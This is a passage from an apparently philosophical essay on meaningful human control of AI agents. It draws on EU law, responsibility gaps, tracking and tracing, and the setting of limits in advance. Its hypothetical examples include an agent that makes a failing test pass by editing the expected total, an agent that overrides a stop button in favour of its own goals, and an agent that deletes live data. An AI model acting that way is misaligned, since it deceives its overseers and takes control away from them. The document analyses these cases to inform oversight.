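The developer can lack any of the four. They might be watching the invoice job in a browser where the stop button closes the window but leaves the agent running on a remote server. Sterz and colleagues would call this button a pseudo-option because pressing it makes no relevant difference. The developer may still have some causal power if they can undo the result, for example by restoring last night's backup, because power over the system's effects also counts.

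The developer may have a working stop button and still lack epistemic access, because they can predict the agent's command correctly without predicting what it will do. For example, they may wrongly believe that the agent is connected to a test copy of the database. They then read the command that overwrites the invoices, understand it, and let it run because it would be harmless on a test copy.

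Self-control can fail even in someone who has all the right information. At eleven at night, the developer means to read the agent's fiftieth request but cannot concentrate on it. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight becomes ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. They count split-second reactions as self-controlled, such as hitting the stop button just before a factory robot injures a worker. Presumably a split-second approval can be self-controlled too, so speed alone does not show that the developer had stopped making decisions.

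Finally, the developer may be alert, well informed and able to stop the agent, but have a bonus that depends on closing the ticket by Friday. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair selection. Such conflicts are common with coding agents because the person who oversees the job is often the one who wants it finished. Making overseers justify their decisions can make things worse, because they may let doubtful outputs through if they have to file a report every time they overrule the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage fitting intentions, though it would not stop someone who means harm.

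The right intentions seem necessary for good oversight but not for control. A developer who hates the company and approves a deletion because they want the data gone is a terrible overseer, but controls the deletion as fully as anyone could.

The other conditions may affect one another. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. People who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how much people felt they knew, not how much they actually knew.

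### Direct control in EU law

The EU's AI Act turns much of this view into legal duties. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(4) sets out what the provider must enable an overseer to do, and Sterz and colleagues match each item to their conditions:

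| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Related conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
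| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power, self-control |

The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, although its large fines give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also notice that the list covers understanding a system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for an agent because a misleading file it reads at step five can be the reason for what it does at step thirty.

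Article 14's requirements are closer to direct control for stopping a system than for predicting its actions. An overseer must be able to understand in general what the system can do, but the list does not require them to foresee each action. The duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even these requirements are hard to meet for AI agents. They think the Act naively assumes that people can follow what the system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified its triggers in advance, which is difficult for situations nobody expected. Halting in a safe state is also impossible if no safe state is available. For example, stopping an agent that has emailed the wrong invoice to half of a company's customers does not make the situation safe.

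Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that assigned a developer to oversee a high-risk agent that the developer could not stop would seem to breach Article 26, because the developer would lack the authority to act. The deployer must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and suspend its use if certain risks arise. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, however, the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. This gap is strange because the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

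These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that corrects invoices probably would not.

The duties also do not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse and colleagues cite delays in writing the technical standards as a key reason.

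### Employees and dogs

One objection to direct control is that people routinely control others whose individual actions they cannot predict. A restaurant manager does not know what a waiter will say to the next table, and a shepherd does not know which way the dog will turn when a sheep breaks from the flock, but it would be odd to conclude that neither is in control. Both know roughly what to expect, have trained the waiter or the dog, and can correct mistakes. If that is enough for control, step 2 of Matthias's argument is false.

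Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that people can predict learning machines statistically, but he thinks this does not help settle responsibility. If 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that guarantees nothing about the one that strands the executive. But an employer has no such guarantee about a waiter either, so requiring one would rule out control over almost anyone.

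A better answer for someone who favours direct control is that the waiter is responsible for their own behaviour. If the waiter insults a customer, there is someone to blame whether or not the manager could have predicted it. Similarly, a military commander has a duty to supervise subordinates, who are also answerable for their own crimes. Asaro worries that autonomous weapons could undermine this duty and so shield commanders from blame. When an AI agent that cannot bear responsibility does harm, there is no one in the position of the waiter or the soldier to blame.

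This answer does not work for the dog, because nobody holds a dog morally responsible. An owner can control a dog without predicting where it will run, as long as it comes when called. If it ignores the call, knowing its habits well does not put the owner in control. So the comparison counts against requiring prediction but supports requiring a way to stop. A sheepdog can also do only a limited amount between one whistle and the next, whereas a coding agent with administrator rights can delete every customer record with one command, and calling it back after that may not help.

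### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, reject Matthias's conclusion. They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either nobody deserves blame for the harm or someone, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, is indirectly to blame.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that a person can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

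This argument is neat but a little too quick. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could say that a harm can call for blame even when nobody is a proper target for it, and that this mismatch is the problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a more persuasive explanation of why people see gaps where there are none. People often mistakenly assume that somebody must be to blame when something terrible happens, but a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes is not to blame. People also make the mistake of looking only at those closest to the harm. In one of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples, a worker is injured at a large industrial plant. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, because the blame belongs to the safety officers and facility managers who had failed to put crucial protections in place.

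They also think it is misleading to ask how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did. If a machine cannot respond to moral reasons, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks there is a gap in responsibility when a young child isn't blamed.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the control gap in place of the responsibility gap. An agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and a machine emulates it by behaving as if it had that ability. In practice, an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human, since people forgive some weaknesses in one another that they need not accept in a product.

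A control gap can exist before anything goes wrong. If a coding agent can delete both the production database and its backups with one call, as the agent at PocketOS could, it probably has a control gap from the moment someone switches it on. The people who built it and set it up have a duty to close the gap. Giving an operator meaningful human control is one way to do this. They could also surround the agent with safety barriers or restrict where and how it operates. They could keep the backups where the agent can't reach them, for example, just as some firms build fixed limits into software to cap the financial risks their staff can take. Another way would be to make the machine a moral agent, but that is not yet practical.

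*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

Defenders of direct control can accept nearly all of this and still object that acceptable risk is not the same as control. Consider an agent that sorts a company's old log files on a machine connected to nothing else. It poses almost no risk, so it has no control gap. But if its named overseer cannot see what it is doing or stop it, they do not control it, though they may not need to. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have shown how an agent can be safe enough to run, and whether it is safe enough is arguably the more important question. But a company that tells its customers a human is in control is making a different claim from saying that the agent is safe enough.

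Indirect blame still requires prediction, though in less detail. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves hold that a person is blameworthy only if they knew, or should have known, that what they did was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. To blame the company that supplied the agent, one therefore has to show that it should have foreseen that an agent with write access might damage records. The company need not have foreseen that the agent would overwrite these invoices on this particular evening.

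Direct control is most plausible if its defenders require prediction and approval only for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. A developer does not need to foresee each file the agent opens, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default with agreed exceptions is already a step towards this restricted view. The view also fits the sheepdog, whose owner can leave most turns to the dog but must be able to call it off before it bites. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous action in time, or decide beforehand which actions are dangerous. In the invoice job, the agent might put the overwrite inside a script that also runs the tests, and a rule that exempts test scripts would allow the overwrite.

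## The view that control requires the system to respond to human reasons

Another view is that the developer controls the invoice job if the agent's behaviour depends in the right way on human reasons, meaning what people care about, so that the agent would leave the old invoices alone if there were good reason to. Nobody has to command, predict or approve each step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out this view in 2018, and most later versions start from their two conditions, tracking and tracing.

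### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software and equipment lies between a person and the result. If those reasons were different, the system would behave differently. The condition extends the responsiveness of guidance control to people and technology together.

The word "tracking" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate his idea with a tennis match. Federer is beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final when some viewers go to make coffee. When they come back, Federer is serving for the match, and they switch off, sure that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and he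 wins again. The viewers have a true belief and good grounds for it, but they don't know that he won, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

Nozick concluded that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would vary with the facts. The same test applies to any method of finding something out. Suppose a soldier uses a sensor system to check whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the presence of children if two statements are true:

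1. If it were the case that children were present, and the soldier used the system to check, the system would indicate that they were present.
2. If it were not the case that children were present, and the soldier used the system to check, the system would not indicate that they were.

Both statements concern what would happen, so a record of correct answers does not establish them. One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples is a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorts new pictures without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf, and it would presumably miss a wolf on grass.

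A coding agent can have the same defect. Suppose an agent overwrites data only in databases with "test" in their names. It has never damaged live data, because the names at this company have always been accurate. Then an administrator connects the name "billing-test" to the live database, and the agent overwrites last year's invoices. Until then, its record was as good as that of an agent that checked what each database contained.

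The tracking condition requires the system to act on people's reasons as well as get the facts right. An agent might correctly classify a database as live and overwrite it anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail to track reasons to people under the influence of strong drugs or a phobia, whose minds cause their actions without rationally controlling them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want it to be possible to demonstrate that a system is responsive. A company can at least try to do this with a coding agent by changing the reasons and running the job again. For example, it could add a note about a court order to preserve the old invoices and see whether the agent still overwrites them. No set of trials can cover every situation, though, and they accept that designers will have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. Designers can also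 make the task easier. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself.

### The tracing condition

A system could respond well to human reasons even though nobody understood it or felt answerable for it. The tracing condition excludes such cases. It requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system meets both of these requirements:

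- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of their own role.

The tracing condition requires that somebody has the right understanding of the system and of their own position. Its name refers to the practice of tracing responsibility back to an earlier fault, such as holding drunk drivers responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, but the condition does not depend on an earlier fault.

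Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an autonomous weapon to show why one person must meet both requirements. The weapon's programmers know its limits well, but they do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Together, the two groups have all the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but nobody who could foresee a mistake feels responsible for preventing it.

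The same split can easily arise between the supplier of a coding agent and its customers. The supplier's engineers may know that the agent sometimes mistakes a live database for a test copy, and expect customers to check. A developer who uses the agent may accept that they will receive any complaints, but believe the agent never makes this mistake. A warning in the documentation would help only if the developer read it and took it seriously. It is unclear whether an unread warning puts the developer "in a position to understand". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more, since they say a strict legal duty is not enough if commanders lack the training and experience to see the weapon's actions as their own.

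Asking people what they believe can reveal such splits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features, and suggests similar interviews about agents that prepare changes to live systems. These could ask, for example, when people believe the agent needs human approval. If the developer and the person who configured the agent give different answers, at least one of them is wrong about how the agent works.

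### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for a single action. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio sort these reasons by their distance from the action. In their example, quoted in Veluwenkamp (2022), a self-driving car steers to the right, and the driver may want to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early and do well at work. All of these reasons explain the same turn. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer to the right now, are simple and close to the action in time. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are broader and further away. Social norms and laws are even more distant.

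A system can respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. Baum and colleagues describe a car that slows down, merges and gives way to pedestrians whenever there is reason to, but does not track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A driver who checked each manoeuvre might find nothing to correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode misclassified a large white truck as a piece of the sky, and the driver died. The car might well have stopped if he had pressed the brake, but its behaviour did not reflect that he surely also wanted to survive the journey.

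In the invoice job, the proximal reasons include running the tests and making the failing ones pass. The distal reason is that customers should pay what they owe. Suppose the agent makes the last failing test pass by changing the total that the test expects. It has done what the developer asked for in their last message, but the next customer will still get a wrong invoice.

An agent's actions can form a pattern that its overseer would reject, even when each action is reasonable on its own. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent that answers a researcher's email declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But most of the people it turns away are her students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher regards supervising them as a central part of her job and would reject the pattern if she saw it.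 This case poses a difficulty for the view that control consists in foreseeing and approving each action, because she could have approved every one of those refusals.

When reasons conflict, the system needs a way to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it should act on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski (2025) explains this rule in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, using their example of a driver called Lucy. Lucy wants to drive herself home, so the car lets her. When its sensors detect an obstruction and she does not slow down, the car takes over, because avoiding a collision serves the more distal reason of safety. On this approach, the car can be under fuller human control when it overrides the driver. Most people would welcome that in a car, but they would be much less comfortable with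 a machine that overrode a person who wanted it to stop.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human and relevant, but it does not specify whose they must be. In the invoice job, the developer wants to close the ticket, the finance department wants correct totals, and the auditors want the original records left untouched. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that whose reasons count depends on the setting and involves a moral judgement. A self-driving car should follow the public traffic rules but perhaps not one driver's private interpretation of them. People who accept the tracking condition can therefore disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

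Veluwenkamp finds another ambiguity, in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on the account he uses it is a mental state. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. The developer is in a similar position if they approve the overwrite because they wrongly believe the agent is connected to a test copy. An agent that tracked the developer's motivating reasons would go ahead, but one that tracked normative reasons would not.

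Veluwenkamp says that other writers on meaningful human control usually describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which makes it a matter of motivating reasons or something close to them. He thinks this is a mistake. The tracking condition is based on theories of responsibility which say that a drug addict lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If those theories are to support the tracking condition, it must concern normative reasons too.

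This reading creates a problem about responsibility. Supporters of the tracking condition also use it to identify who is responsible, because they think the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control of it. But according to some moral theories, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. Under classical utilitarianism, for example, everyone should bring about as much happiness as possible. If such a theory is true, a self-driving car's operator and designer have the same reasons, so the fact that the car tracks those reasons cannot show which of them is responsible.

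Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but that would commit them to rejecting many widely held moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would then need a new justification for the tracking condition. He prefers to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and to leave that job to the tracing condition. (Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's roles and so do belong to particular people.)

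His preferred solution is tidy, but it weakens the link between tracking and control. If a system only has to respond to good reasons, no matter whose they are, the tracking condition specifies how the system should behave but not who is in charge of it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own discussion of an unlawful attack shows the same tension. A commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but she uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control. It responds to the commander's reasons, although those reasons are wrong, and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to. She also understands the weapon and would clearly be to blame.

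They seem right about this. The commander got exactly the attack she wanted, and it would be strange if she could deny having controlled it by pointing out how bad her reasons were. But on Veluwenkamp's reading the weapon probably fails the tracking condition, because the normative reasons counted against the attack and the weapon did not respond to them. He may be right about what makes a system behave well, but the commander's case suggests that a person can control a system that behaves very badly.

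### When reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking is also harder to apply when the reasons do not favour one option. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not exactly equal in value either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the choice, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this the underdetermination of choice by reasons and thinks it is common.

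A coding agent is likely to meet choices like this. Suppose it could correct the rounding error with a small patch or by rewriting the billing code. The patch is quick and unlikely to break anything, while the rewrite would make future errors easier to find. The developer's reasons may support both options without favouring either. If so, learning that the patch would take ten minutes less than expected would not make it the better choice.

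Kozlovski argues that none of three proposals for tracking solves this problem. The first is to track only normative reasons, but those often fail to settle the choice. Even when they do settle it, the results can be odd. If a gambling addict told his car to drive him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund, he would have strong normative reasons not to go, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse.

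The second proposal, from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), is to restrict a system to an explicit set of morally acceptable conditions of use. For example, a car might have to ignore its passengers' reasons for choosing a destination and stay off lawns except in an emergency. This would deal with the case of the gambler, but reasons can still leave open what the system should do within the permitted conditions.

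The third proposal is to rank reasons by how proximal they are. Kozlovski takes this to mean giving each reason a score, and objects that there may be no common unit for measuring them. He imagines an officer who has to balance justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation, when responding to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. A computer could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but he thinks the calculation would be absurd because several responses are reasonable and none is best. This objection may be a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose rule only needs reasons to be ordered by distance, not scored. However, that order does not help when two equally distant reasons support different actions.

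Underdetermination also makes tracing harder if people rely on explanations to see what a system is doing. Kozlovski describes an AI system that recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, when the reasons would have supported either choice. Telling the doctor that patient A is younger does not explain the recommendation, because other facts favoured patient B. To answer for the decision, she would need to know what trade-offs the designers built into the system.

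Defenders of the tracking condition could reply that a system tracks reasons well enough if it always picks one of the acceptable options. That seems fair as a standard of good behaviour, but when the agent chooses the rewrite, the developer's reasons do not explain why it chose that over the patch, so something else determined the choice. The agent could hand such choices back to the developer, and some theorists want systems to make no recommendation in these cases. Kozlovski points out that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. In a job with sixty actions, for example, the developer might have to spend the whole evening answering questions.

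### Good behaviour without control

An agent might run a company's billing on a remote server that nobody at the company can reach. It keeps records that a court has ordered preserved, and it gives struggling customers more time to pay when company policy allows it. If the policy changed, so would its behaviour. The overseer reads its log every morning and has never found anything to object to, but could not stop the agent if they did. The agent behaves well, but it is hard to see how the overseer controls it.

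A defender of the tracking condition might answer that an agent nobody can stop does not respond to human reasons, because an agent that carried on when its overseer wanted it to stop would be failing to track a reason to stop. This answer works only if the overseer's wish is always a sufficient reason to stop, and under the rule that governed Lucy's car it is not. Pressing a stop button expresses a very proximal reason, and the agent could ignore it whenever stopping would conflict with a more distal goal, such as sending out correct invoices on time. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the agent could also ignore an overseer who was mistaken about the need to stop. Either way, the agent stops only when its own assessment of the reasons favours stopping.

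A patient under general anaesthetic is in a similar position. The surgeon responds to the patient's interests throughout the operation and would change the plan if those interests required it, but the patient does not control the surgery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own comparison also shows that tracking is not enough for control. They liken tracking to the way a tracker fund follows the stock market, but the traders whose deals move the market do not control the fund.

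Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values. This description makes it easier to see that tracking leaves out controllability. Baum and colleagues mention engineers who want designers to aim for controllability, including the ability to interrupt and override a system, as well as alignment. If those are two aims, a system can achieve one without the other. For example, the commander's weapon behaves badly even though it is under control, and the billing agent behaves well even though its overseer does not control it.

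Control matters even when an agent behaves well, because its good behavior may depend on the wrong feature. The wolf and husky program sorted its pictures perfectly until someone showed it the wrong background, and nobody could have told from its earlier results that it was tracking the snow. Nor can the overseer tell from the billing agent's excellent log which feature the agent is responding to. If it is the wrong one, the overseer may find out only when the agent does something terrible, and by then they will need a way to stop it.

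The tracing condition answers part of this objection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system, however intelligent and responsive to reasons, is not under meaningful human control unless someone has the understanding that tracing requires. So if the billing agent ran well but no one understood what it could do, they would agree that it was not under control.

But the condition as they state it requires understanding, and a person can understand a system that they have no power over. The overseer of the billing agent may know exactly what it can do, including that nobody can stop it, and may fully accept that angry customers would be right to blame them. They would then meet both parts of the condition and still be unable to stop the agent. A list that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote includes the view of Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that a general considering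 an autonomous weapon must assess whether anyone could deactivate it immediately. A general who correctly concludes that nobody could would understand the weapon but still have no way to deactivate it.

Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a stricter requirement for tracing, that there be people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. They also hold that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A pilot, for example, should find out before take-off whether he can override the collision-avoidance system. If preventing harm is part of the overseer's job, the billing agent's overseer should have discovered that they could not prevent it, and perhaps should have refused the role.

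Later writers have tended to add the missing power to intervene to the concept. Kozlovski takes tracing to require that the responsible person can feasibly act on their responsibility. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes tracing as the presence of people able to exert control over the system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, include effective intervention in their definition of meaningful human control, along with understanding and responsibility. The weapons debate already had a similar element, since Article 36's list of factors included a chance for people to intervene in time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly holds that a role has control over a coding agent only if it comes with an effective way to intervene, although it admits that it has no strong evidence for this practice.

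If tracing includes the power to prevent harm, the objection is much weaker, but two difficulties remain. The first is that the suitable person can be anywhere in the chain. An engineer at the supplier who could shut down the billing agent might satisfy the condition even if the named overseer had no power to prevent harm.

The other difficulty concerns when a person must have the power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time. Whoever switched on the billing agent could have left it off, and if they understood what it would do, they controlled whether it ran. For some actions this is enough. An archer cannot call back an arrow, but a good archer still controls where it goes, because very little can change before it lands. The invoice job, with its sixty actions in one evening, may be short enough to be similar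 if the developer has prepared it well. An agent that runs a company's billing for a year is different because the customers, the prices and the law may all change after someone switches it on.

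## The view that control can be exercised in advance

If an archer controls an arrow by aiming it, perhaps a developer can control an AI agent by deciding beforehand what it is for, what it may access and when it must check with a human. The military version of this idea is older and simpler.

### The last moment of control

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that people keep control of a weapon that finds its own targets if they plan its use properly. In the long planning process he describes, NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets. Military staff then analyse the commander's goals, develop and check particular targets, compare the available weapons, assign one, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. They consider the law of war at each stage. So when a weapon picks out a tank by itself, people have already decided what to attack, where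 and with what. Roorda thinks that anyone who says the human is "out of the loop" must be defining the loop very narrowly.

The planning leads up to what he calls the central decision, which is the decision to let things go past the point where people can still influence the weapon's direct effects. A sniper reaches this point by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, the point comes some time after launch. With a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, before the platform has found any. Whoever makes the central decision has to be convinced that the effects will stay within the law and the commander's orders, and for that they need to know at least five things:

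- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon is likely to work and what it will do;
- how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the orders require.

Someone who is not convinced should postpone the attack or cancel it. They can also make the judgement easier, for example by shrinking the area, shortening the mission, or restricting the weapon to targets that look nothing like the civilian objects nearby. The weapon doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians by itself, because the law of war requires lawful results, which careful use can secure as well as clever software can. Roorda notes that this may lead commanders to put tighter limits on a more sophisticated weapon, because they understand less well how it will respond.

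In the invoice job, the point of no return depends on whether the developer watches the terminal. If they watch, each command has its own point of no return, roughly when it reaches the database. If they walk away, there is only one for the whole evening, when they press Enter. Before pressing it, they have to judge how the situation might change over some sixty actions, and the agent itself will cause most of those changes.

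Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Roorda's position with Asaro and O'Connell's demand for a human decision close to each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think control at the planning stage is too permissive, because it helps little with targets of opportunity, which people pursue as they come up, and because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, which is especially worrying where there are civilians. Roorda can answer that planners may avoid such operations, which he lists as one of their options. But a coding agent works almost entirely on targets of opportunity. The developer did not know which file contained the rounding error, and finding it was part of the agent's job.

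### Extending a person's will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends the view that people can control a weapon in advance, even one that nobody can guide or override after launch. He argues that a rule requiring direct human control of each attack would also forbid anti-missile systems he considers unobjectionable. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

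Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A person who knows this can keep it away from building sites, send it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home, and program it to switch itself off after an hour. Each limit rules out some mistakes. Some limits are physical. For example, a weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, whatever its software does. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says that the person who sent it was still in control of it, just as a soldier who throws a grenade controls the grenade without controlling the path of every fragment.

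Wood also uses control in advance to argue against the tracking condition. He imagines a thermostat that senses how warm he feels and adjusts his office to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat does not respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but it is under Wood's control, and he is at fault for forgetting his colleague. This seems right, and it fits the case of the commander who controls a weapon in an unlawful attack.

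Wood's view has a less attractive consequence. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air has control over the gun, though not over where each bullet lands, and is using that control in a criminally negligent way. By the same standard, a developer who gives an agent administrator rights and goes to bed has control over the agent. But the company's customers care about what happened to their invoices, which corresponds to where the bullets land. Wood also has a stricter standard, which is hard to reconcile with the gun example. He says that competence is essential, and that a person should know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results and to narrow them. He assumes good faith and excludes systems that keep learning in the field.

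Wood's most useful distinction for AI agents is between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which a person offloads it. An autonomous weapon can extend a soldier's will if the soldier has decided what to attack and set the limits. A person can offload their will to decision-support software, even though it only recommends targets, because people who see the recommendation first tend to defer to it. On his view, a person who approves every recommended strike may be less in control than one who launches a weapon that nobody can recall. A coding agent could be either kind. If the developer asks the agent to suggest its own limits and accepts whatever it suggests, they have deferred to it at the one stage where they could have exercised control in advance.

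### The secretary agent

An AI agent given a broad job needs much richer instructions than a thermostat, which regulates one quantity, or an anti-tank weapon, which looks for one kind of object. Baum and colleagues try to work out what these instructions should contain. Their example is the researcher whose agent answers her email. She heads a research group, and the agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

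An overseer who approves every action is doing the work herself again, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she only checks overall patterns from time to time, she finds a harm after it has built up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

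In the research group, the agent keeps refusing students' requests for meetings because journalists and collaborators booked earlier. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a plausible reason to see it. Each disclosure is defensible, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow. To recognise either pattern as wrong, someone has to compare it with her commitments to supervise students and protect confidential work. Baum and colleagues conclude that the agent needs these commitments, her distal reasons, before it starts.

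Managers have a similar problem with their staff and often solve it. The management writer Peter Drucker recommended setting goals and limits beforehand, leaving people alone while they work, and assessing the results. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, gave the supervisor five tasks: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for next time. As automation increases, monitoring becomes less feasible, so more depends on the work before and after the run. But a human secretary would learn from the rest of the group that students come first, and the head could ask whether the secretary understood why that mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method works reliably with an AI agent, so the head has to write her commitments down.

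### The written agenda

They call the resulting document a normative agenda and give it four kinds of content. The examples here apply these to the invoice job.

| Part of the agenda | What the overseer writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what takes priority in a conflict | Customers should pay what they owe; this matters more than closing the ticket tonight |
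| Authorisation limits | Which actions, tools, data and people are off limits | The agent may edit the billing code and read invoices, but may not change existing ones |
| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when no rule settles the matter | Auditors rely on the original records |
| Triggers for referring back | When the agent must stop and ask a person | A correction would affect more than ten customers, or the agent is unsure which database it is using |

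The agenda does not have to be complete. The head of the research group might let her agent decline unsolicited media requests but want an exception for an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Nobody can list every such exception beforehand. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to consist of reasons that normally hold but that other reasons can outweigh, and want the overseer to mark the questions she has not yet decided.

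Some mechanism also has to make the agent follow the agenda. It could be training that disposes the agent to follow it, a restriction inside the agent's decision process (such as a gate on certain tools), or a barrier outside the agent (such as the developer's read-only database account). Without such a mechanism, the agenda is only a statement of what the overseer wants.

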